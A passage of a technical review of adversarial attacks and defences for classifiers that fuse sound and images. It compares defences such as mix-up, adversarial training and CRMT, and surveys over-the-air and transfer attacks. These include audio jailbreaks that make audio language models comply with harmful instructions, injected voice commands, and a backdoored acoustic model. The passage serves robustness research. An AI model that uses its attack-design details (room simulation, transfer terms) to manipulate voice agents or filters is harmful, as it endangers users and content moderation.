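One rival defence in the same experiments, the prototype conformity loss, seems better at first. It was designed for image classifiers and gathers the features of each class around a central point. On MIT-MUSIC, a classifier trained with it gets 83.65% of clean clips right and 81.73% under an FGSM attack on the sound, a difference of two clips.

This is because the fused classifier works almost entirely from the image, like model R in the invented example earlier. It scores 37.50% when only the image is attacked and 36.54% when both streams are attacked, so clean sound helps it classify just one more clip correctly. Under the momentum attack, the two scores are identical.

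Tian and Xu proposed a score, relative improvement, to catch such cases. It adds the clean accuracy to the average accuracy under the three attacks (sound, image and both), and subtracts the same sum for the undefended classifier:

RI = (clean + average under attack) for the defence − (clean + average under attack) without it.

For the full defence on MIT-MUSIC under FGSM, this is (90.38 + 56.41) − (88.46 + 37.50), or 20.83. The prototype loss scores 9.60. A classifier that uses only the image scores −9.29, because it loses more accuracy on clean clips and under the image attack combined than it gains from being unaffected by the sound attack.

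Under the momentum attack, however, the score becomes misleading. The image-only classifier, which ignores sound, gets +16.03 on MIT-MUSIC and positive scores on the other two datasets. On Kinetics-Sounds, the prototype loss scores 19.44, higher than Tian and Xu's own defence at 15.45. The stronger attack leaves the undefended classifier with so little accuracy that relying on one untouched stream greatly raises the average. On MIT-MUSIC, the image-only classifier gains 61.5 points under the sound attack. Even divided by three, that gain far exceeds the 6.7 points it loses on clean clips.

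A simpler check is to report clean accuracy beside the lower of the two accuracies under single-stream attack. Under the momentum attack on MIT-MUSIC, that lower accuracy is 27.88% for Tian and Xu's defence, 17.31% for the prototype loss and 11.54% for the image-only classifier. On Kinetics-Sounds, the prototype loss has a higher figure than Tian and Xu's defence (20.26% against 16.04%), but its clean accuracy is 64.50%, below the 66.08% of an image-only classifier.

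### Training on mixed or attacked clips

Some defences leave the design of the classifier alone and change what it learns from. In mix-up, the training program blends two clips i and j of different classes, and blends their labels in the same proportion:

sound = α aᵢ + (1 − α) aⱼ, images = α vᵢ + (1 − α) vⱼ, label = α yᵢ + (1 − α) yⱼ.

Blending clips is meant to make predictions change gradually between classes, with no sudden jumps for an attacker to exploit. Li, Qu and colleagues blended only clips from classes whose examples were densely packed, but where a random point between two examples received the class's label less than half the time.

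Adversarial training is the more direct method. At every step, it computes perturbations that raise the current model's loss, then adjusts the model to lower its loss on the perturbed clips:

minimise over the model's parameters: the average of max L(F(a + δₐ, v + δᵥ), y).

Ten-step PGD adds about ten forward and backward passes to every update, while mix-up needs only a weighted average. Li, Qu and colleagues therefore present mix-up as the alternative that takes little computation. They report mean average precision for AudioSet and accuracy for Kinetics-Sounds.

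| Training | AudioSet, clean | AudioSet, both attacked | Kinetics-Sounds, clean | Kinetics-Sounds, both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.427 | 0.182 | 86.5% | 5.0% |
| Mix-up | 0.424 | 0.234 | 85.5% | 15.2% |
| Adversarial training | 0.397 | 0.199 | – | – |

In these experiments, mix-up protects better than adversarial training and barely reduces performance on clean data. But the adversarial training used a fast method with a single gradient step per clip, so it was a weak baseline. The attacks on the defended models altered both streams, so these results don't show whether mix-up helps a model use a clean stream when the other is attacked.

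Yang, Wei and colleagues filled that gap in 2024 by retesting several defences on Kinetics-Sounds, attacking one stream at a time. They used PGD with a Euclidean budget of 1.0, and the table shows accuracy in percent. The last row combines their method, CRMT, with adversarial training.

| Training | Clean | Images attacked | Sound attacked | Images removed | Sound removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
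| Ordinary | 64.3 | 61.6 | 11.0 | 48.0 | 23.0 |
| Mix-up | 66.9 | 62.6 | 14.7 | 45.0 | 25.6 |
| Tian and Xu's defence | 62.7 | 57.6 | 31.4 | 46.6 | 23.9 |
| Adversarial training | 65.6 | 63.2 | 36.9 | 48.2 | 26.2 |
| CRMT with adversarial training | 76.2 | 69.8 | 46.4 | 54.7 | 62.6 |

Under the sound attack, mix-up gains less than four points, while adversarial training gains 26. In another test from the same study, on a classifier that receives frames and motion, mix-up reduced accuracy under a joint PGD attack from 43.1% with ordinary training to 19.2%. Only the 2022 results therefore support mix-up as a less computationally demanding substitute for adversarial training.

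The last row shows that a classifier with the same encoders can reach 62.6% without sound. Against that figure, every defence in the table fails when the sound is false. Tian and Xu's defence and plain adversarial training seem to beat discarding the sound only because their classifiers do so badly with images alone, at 23.9% and 26.2%. When the images are false, every classifier passes, including the undefended one, because the attack on the images was so weak.

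Training a classifier to cope with missing streams doesn't teach it to cope with manipulated ones. Yang, Wei and colleagues tested a method built for missing inputs, which kept 46.7% accuracy without sound, twice as much as ordinary training. A joint PGD attack with half the budget cut the method's accuracy to 31.3%, less than five points above the ordinary classifier's.

Adversarial training reduces clean performance by widely varying amounts. There was no reduction in the 2024 table, where the perturbations were small, and a reduction of 0.03 in mean average precision on AudioSet. On film reviews, Yang, Lin and colleagues found that training the whole model on perturbed inputs gave a clean accuracy of 61.23%, compared with 79.82% for the undefended model and 82.03% for odd-one-out fusion. They report that the same model scored 74.38% with the voice attacked, but its accuracy under the strongest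 attack can't exceed 61.23%, because an attacker could leave the voice unchanged.

### Strengthening the weaker stream

CRMT, which stands for certifiable robust multi-modal training, starts from the formula for the smallest perturbation that can change a decision. An attacker who alters both streams needs a perturbation at least as long as

(lead of the correct class) / √[(cₐτₐ)² + (cᵥτᵥ)²],

where c is a stream's weight in the decision and τ its sensitivity, as in the single-stream version given earlier. A designer can raise this bound by increasing the lead or by shifting weight away from the more sensitive stream. In an ordinary last layer, the same numbers determine both, so improving one may spoil the other.

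Yang, Wei and colleagues separate them. Within each stream, they force the directions that represent the classes to have length 1 and to stand at right angles to each other. A separate set of weights then controls how much each stream counts towards each class. Training has two steps:

1. Train the whole classifier with an extra loss that enlarges the smaller of the two streams' margins.
2. Fix the encoders and class directions, and adjust only the stream weights to raise the average bound.

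The extra loss in the first step is the sum of e^(−margin) over the streams. Suppose there is one rival class and the margins are 5 for sound and 0 for images (invented numbers). The sum is 0.007 + 1, so over 99% of the training signal goes to the images, which would get almost none in ordinary training.

The method needs little more training than usual, since one round of the two steps gives most of the gain. Using right-angled class directions without either step didn't improve robustness. The benefit is smaller in other designs. In a transformer trained on VGGSound that mixes sound and images before the last layer, applying only the first step raised accuracy under a sound attack from 22.8% to 23.7%.

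Adding CRMT to adversarial training gives the best result in the table above because it raises accuracy before the attack, but the attack still lowers accuracy by about as much. Under the sound attack, adversarial training alone loses 28.7 points (from 65.6% to 36.9%), and the combination loses 29.8 (from 76.2% to 46.4%). Under joint attacks, the losses are 14.9 and 16.0 points, respectively.

The experiments also show less than the word "certifiable" suggests. The bound is a guarantee only if τ is a true upper limit on the stream's sensitivity, and computing τ for a deep network takes a lot of computation. The paper's tables report accuracy under particular attacks, which a better attack could lower. Those white-box attacks do test the complete defence, as they do for mix-up and adversarial training, because none of these methods adds anything at test time that an attacker would have to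 get around.

### A curriculum of attacks

The most recent of these defences is the adversarial training that Zhang, Liang and colleagues published in 2025 along with their attacks. Computing a separate perturbation for every moment of a clip is slow, and neighbouring moments are similar, so the algorithm divides the clip into segments and samples some of the frames and sound in each. It then optimises one perturbation for the sample and copies it to the rest of the segment. Sampling more of the clip improves the defence but takes longer, and beyond a certain point the further improvement is small.

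The curriculum then varies the difficulty in cycles. Early in each cycle, the attacks take few steps and use a small share of the clip, and training switches off few units in the fusion layer. All three then increase together. This is meant to stop the classifier from adapting to one strength of attack while staying vulnerable to others. In a test on one classifier, a constant setting of 20% improved the rate of successful defence by 3.8%, and varying the setting smoothly from 5% to 20% added another 1.4%.

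On average across eight Kinetics-Sounds classifiers, the full method resisted attack 2.28% better than CRMT with adversarial training. All the methods that used adversarial training outperformed mix-up and Tian and Xu's defence, by a gap of 10.9%. This agrees with the retest by Yang, Wei and colleagues.

The 2.28% lead is less convincing. The method trains on perturbations made with the researchers' own attack objective, which they also used to test every defence, while the competing defences had trained on other attacks. The results also cover only the success rates of joint attacks, so they don't show how many clean clips the defended classifiers get right, or how the classifiers perform when only one stream is attacked. A classifier trained only on joint attacks hasn't been trained to rely on the intact stream in that case.

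### When does dropping the sound pay?

Under the strongest sound attack that each study reports, none of these defences does as well as a good classifier that has no sound input. That classifier gives up accuracy on every clean clip, however, so the better choice depends on how common attacks are. Let C be the defended classifier's clean accuracy, A its accuracy with the sound attacked, and U the accuracy of a classifier without sound. If a share p of the clips has false sound, the fused classifier averages C − p(C − A). It falls below U when p exceeds

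(C − U) / (C − A).

The table applies this to the three defences that have suitable figures. The MIT-MUSIC rows use the momentum attack. Both Kinetics-Sounds rows use 62.6% for U, the highest accuracy that any classifier in the retest reached without sound.

| Test set | Defence | C | A | U | Dropping sound is better above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC-Kitchens | None | 30.2 | 0.0 | 25.6 | 15% |
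| | Odd-one-out fusion | 31.4 | 22.1 | 25.6 | 62% |
| MIT-MUSIC | None | 88.5 | 20.2 | 81.7 | 10% |
| | Tian and Xu's defence | 90.4 | 64.4 | 81.7 | 33% |
| Kinetics-Sounds | None | 64.3 | 11.0 | 62.6 | 3% |
| | CRMT with adversarial training | 76.2 | 46.4 | 62.6 | 46% |

The three tests differ in task, attack and budget, so their thresholds can't be used to rank the defences. Within each test, though, fusion is worthwhile at a much higher rate of attack with the defence than without it. A stronger attack would lower A and therefore the threshold.

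Dropping the sound also leaves a classifier with no other input to use if the attacker targets the images. On MIT-MUSIC, the momentum attack on the image cuts the image-only classifier's accuracy to 11.54%, while Tian and Xu's defended classifier keeps 27.88%.

Averages are a suitable measure for a service that handles mostly unaltered clips, but attackers choose which clips to alter. Someone trying to get one banned video past a content filter may alter only one clip in a million, far below any threshold in the table. At that rate, the filter's owner would be right to keep using sound because it helps with the other clips, even though a filter without sound would have been more likely to catch the banned video.

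## When can a real attacker reach only one stream?

A filter for uploaded videos and a front-porch camera might run the same fused classifier, but attackers would have different access to each. An uploader can edit every pixel and sound sample before sending the file. Someone outside the house with a loudspeaker can only add sound to what the microphone picks up, and doesn't know what the camera will record at that moment.

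### Who controls which stream

| Setting | Attacker | Sound | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home camera | Someone nearby with a loudspeaker | Can add to it | Out of reach |
| Voice assistant with a camera | Someone who has hidden a loudspeaker in the room | Can add to it | Out of reach |
| Meeting system | Someone in the room with a phone | Can add to it | Out of reach |
| Meeting system | A remote participant | Controls their own | Controls their own |
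| Compromised microphone | Malware between the microphone and the model | Full control | Out of reach |
| Uploaded video | The uploader | Full control | Full control |

Sound is easier to reach alone than images because it passes through doors and around corners. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists an attack that sends voice commands to a speech recogniser through a physical barrier. To reach only the images, an attacker has to put something silent in view, such as a poster.

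A single device can sometimes affect both streams. *Giving AI a Headache* (2026) concerns acoustic attacks on computer vision, so a loudspeaker may disturb the camera as well as the microphone. A television playing a false clip in front of a home camera also reaches both streams.

Single-stream results understate the threat from uploaded videos, because the uploader usually controls both the sound and the images. An attacker who controls both streams can always leave one alone, so the best joint attack does at least as much damage as the best single-stream attack under the same limits on how much each stream can be changed. In Tian and Xu's FGSM tests, attacking both streams did far more damage than attacking either one. However, an attacker who releases a tampered song that other people add to their videos controls only the sound.

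Malware in a microphone comes closest to the laboratory version of a sound-only attack, because it alters the samples after the microphone has captured the sound. Unlike most laboratory attackers, however, it has to act while the sound is arriving and has no access to the images unless it has also taken over the camera. It therefore needs something like the universal perturbation in *SoundBreak*. *SoundBreak* lists compromised microphones, nearby loudspeakers and transmission channels as possible attack routes.

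### What a room does to a perturbation

An attacker with a loudspeaker faces more uncertainty. *AudioFool* (Fakih, Kanj and colleagues, 2023) lists three things this attacker can't know in advance: what the user will say, when they will start, and how loud the perturbation will be when it reaches the device. Timing alone can make an ordinary perturbation fail. At 8,000 samples per second, sound travels about four centimetres between samples, so sound from a loudspeaker ten metres away arrives 233 samples late.

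The room adds echoes, and the loudspeaker and microphone strengthen some frequencies and weaken others. If a is the user's sound and δ the perturbation, the microphone records roughly

r = hᵤ ∗ a + g · hₛ ∗ shift(δ, d) + n.

Here hᵤ and hₛ describe the paths from the user and the loudspeaker to the microphone. The operation ∗, called convolution, adds up the direct sound and its delayed, weaker echoes. The perturbation arrives with loudness g and delay d, and n is background noise. The attacker looks for a δ that works under typical conditions:

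maximise the average of L(F(r, v), y) over the user's sounds, images, paths, loudness, delays and noise.

In practice, the attacker simulates new conditions at every optimisation step. For example, *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) mixed adversarial music with random speech, simulated echo and white noise during optimisation. Fakih and colleagues instead handle timing by choosing how much of each frequency the perturbation contains and keeping that mixture constant, so it hardly matters when the sound starts.

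Whether an attack works at all can depend on these simulations. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) tried to make Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts sound but not images, output a chosen command. They played four seconds of noise from a laptop, recorded it on a phone and gave the recording to the model. The model never output the command when they optimised the noise without simulation, or with only random time shifts and added noise. When they combined time shifts with random removal of frequency bands, 70% of the outputs contained the command, and with all three methods, 100% did. Each figure comes from only ten outputs, and nobody was speaking during the recording.

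The successful recording was also fragile. Changing its sample rate by 20% stopped the attack, as did compressing it with EnCodec, a neural audio codec, at every setting. This matters because meeting systems compress sound before sending it. However, EnCodec isn't typically used for calls, and an attacker could include compression in the simulation.

A loudspeaker can't easily remove anything from the user's speech, because its sound waves would have to arrive exactly out of phase with the speech to cancel it. But an attack that edits a spectrogram can lower the energy in a frequency band as easily as raise it.

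### Success rates through the air

The tests closest to the home and assistant settings play the attack while someone else is speaking. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) played disguised voice commands over a user's request to a voice agent. The disguises included ultrasound, distorted speech and foreign languages. With the loudspeaker half a metre away and facing the device, the average success rate was 69%. At an angle of 90 degrees, it was 28%. In separate trials at two to five metres, a foreign-language command succeeded in 10 of 12 combinations of model and distance. The attacks used whole commands rather than small perturbations, and the ultrasonic version required a signal generator, an amplifier and a special loudspeaker.

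Liu and colleagues propose a defence that separates the voices in a recording and blocks commands from a second speaker. In the noise of a real meeting, it wrongly blocked 70 of 200 harmless requests.

*PhantomSound* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2023) attacked commercial speech services without access to their parameters. A hidden microphone records the victim's usual commands. The attacker then searches for a perturbation by querying the service, and a hidden loudspeaker plays it when the victim next speaks. Causing any error took about 300 queries and five minutes, while producing a chosen command took about 1,500 queries and 25 minutes. The attack worked over the air on five commercial devices.

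*Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* (2026) reports a word error rate of at least 80% when one loudspeaker played speech and another, a metre from the microphone on the opposite side, played the attack. But the attacker had planted a weakness in the model during training, which requires a much stronger form of access.

In other tests, the attacker doesn't have to compete with a live speaker. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered the features of recorded speech and turned them back into sound. When they played the result through a loudspeaker and recorded it on phones, the word error rate was 78.23%, compared with 7.45% for clean speech played and recorded the same way. People still understood the altered speech. Because this method rebuilds the entire utterance, it suits an attacker who supplies the recording, not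 one who interferes with another person's speech. *AudioJailbreak* (2025) presents an attack that can be played after the user's request and makes audio language models comply with harmful instructions. It succeeded 30–70% of the time from three metres, and simulating room echo while searching for the attack audio greatly improved the results.

Test conditions can favour the attacker. The recordings in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* come from a soundproof studio, with the loudspeaker 30 centimetres from the microphone. Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, notes that people can usually hear over-the-air attacks.

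None of these physical tests measured whether a camera would have helped. The physical sound attacks listed in *Safety in Embodied AI* target speech recognisers and voice verifiers. No one seems to have published a physical attack on only one stream of a model that combines sound and image.

### A fused robot in simulated rooms

The nearest substitute is a simulation. *Sound Adversarial Audio-Visual Navigation* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) placed a robot with a camera and two microphones in computer models of real buildings, where it had to find the source of a sound. A second, hostile source could move around and change its volume and type of sound, but had to stay quieter than the target. The simulator included echoes, and the attack did not alter the images.

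The score counts how often the robot reaches the target, with deductions for detours. A perfect score is 1.

| Hostile sound | Robot trained without it | Robot trained with it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.721 | 0.742 |
| Fixed behaviour | 0.375 | 0.667 |
| Random behaviour | 0.388 | 0.557 |
| Learned behaviour | 0.389 | 0.552 |

The hostile sound nearly halved the first robot's score. A source that had learned to interfere did no more harm than one that behaved randomly, so the loss probably came from ordinary distraction. Clean images couldn't resolve the confusion, because they show the building's layout but not which sound is the target. Yu and colleagues did not test the robot in a real house.

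### Patterns in front of a camera

The image attacks in most of the experiments described so far change every pixel slightly, whereas a printed pattern, such as a poster, changes only the pixels it covers but can change them completely. Its size in the picture therefore matters more than the strength of its colours. A poster that fills 5% of a 224-by-224-pixel frame covers about 2,500 pixels, but only about 630 from twice as far away.

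The pattern also has to work from different angles, under different lighting, and despite blur, video compression and the printer's limited colours. As with sound, the attacker can simulate these conditions and optimise the pattern's average performance across them. A screen can show a changing pattern and supplies its own light, but glare and flicker may spoil the image.

The audio-visual speech recogniser AV-HuBERT receives only a small crop around the speaker's mouth, so a poster on the wall never enters its input, though it might confuse the software that finds the face. To alter only the lip video in a live conversation, an attacker would have to put something on the speaker's face, project light onto it or tamper with the camera. There appears to be no published physical test, on this or any other model, of a false visual pattern combined with clean sound.

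### Attacking a model that the attacker has never seen

Most owners of upload filters and commercial assistants keep their models' parameters secret. Guo and colleagues queried the service they attacked. An attacker who can't do this needs a perturbation that transfers from another model.

In the 2025 tests by Zhang, Liang and colleagues, the joint FGSM attack had an average success rate of 31.7% on the seven event classifiers it was not computed on. They describe success as misclassification of an attacked clip. If that includes clips the classifiers would have misclassified anyway, the perturbation caused misclassification in less than 31.7% of clips on average.

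They then added two terms to the attack, which maximises

classification loss − λ₁ · (variation over time) − λ₂ · (similarity of sound and image features).

The first term measures how much the average of the sound features at each moment varies during the clip, and does the same for the images. Lowering the variation steers the perturbation towards features that persist through the clip, such as a dog that stays in view, and away from brief details that another classifier might ignore. The attack also transforms the clip at random during the search, for example by blurring or hiding parts of it.

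The second term pushes the sound and image features apart. Zhang, Liang and colleagues had compared four standard attacks and found that those that transferred better left the two sets of features less similar. Four attacks are too few to show that the lower similarity caused the better transfer, but lowering it directly did make their attack more successful.

The first addition did 15.7% better than an earlier attack designed for transfer. The 95.2% average for the two together includes the classifier used to compute the perturbations. Even if the attack fooled that classifier every time, the average for the other seven would still be about 94.5%.

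Transfer in this test was relatively easy. The eight classifiers combine two image encoders, two sound encoders and two fusion methods, so five of the seven unseen classifiers shared at least one type of encoder with the source. All eight were also trained on the same dataset. Commercial models may differ much more. The researchers report no transfer results for attacks that perturbed only the sound or only the images, so it is unknown how much a clean stream would reduce these rates.

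*SoundBreak* tests sound-only transfer, but mainly with a weak attack. A perturbation computed on VideoLLaMA2 turned 10.27% of that model's correct answers wrong, compared with 4.61% on Qwen 2.5 Omni and 3.62% on Qwen 3 Omni. The low rates on the Qwen models don't show that the attack transfers poorly, because it did little damage even on VideoLLaMA2. It kept 45% of its original effect on Qwen 2.5 Omni, and a perturbation computed on Qwen 3 Omni kept 86% of its effect on Qwen 2.5 Omni (3.80% against 4.40%). Without a random-noise control, we can't tell whether such small changes came from the attack or whether any added sound would cause them.

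The test therefore gives little evidence about the much stronger attacks described earlier. To check whether its encoder attack transfers, *SoundBreak* only compared encoder outputs for clean and attacked sound. Their similarity was 0.50 on VideoLLaMA2's encoder and 0.62 on PANN, a separate sound classifier, so the perturbation disturbed both. The similarity was at least 0.70 on the two Qwen encoders.

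In 2026, Liao and colleagues found that altered speech optimised on Whisper-small transferred substantially to other speech recognisers. It gave word error rates of 52.96% on Whisper-large and about 40% on two recognisers with different designs. None of these models used lip video.

### Which settings the experiments cover

The white-box experiments on fused models best fit an attacker who knows the model and can edit a digital sound track but not the images. This could be malware in a microphone connected to a publicly available model. *SoundBreak*'s universal perturbation fits an attack on a live microphone, while Tian and Xu's separate perturbation for each clip better fits tampering with a stored recording's sound. Someone who uploads a video can change both the sound and the images, so the joint-attack results apply there. The transfer tests show that secrecy alone may not protect an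 upload filter if the attacker can train similar classifiers.

An attacker could play sound from a loudspeaker near a home camera, an assistant or a meeting. Physical tests show that such sound can defeat audio-only models, and digital tests show that false sound can override clean images, but nobody has measured both effects in one physical test. An experimenter could do so by playing an attack to an omni-modal model with its camera uncovered and then covered, and comparing the errors with those caused by ordinary noise of the same loudness.
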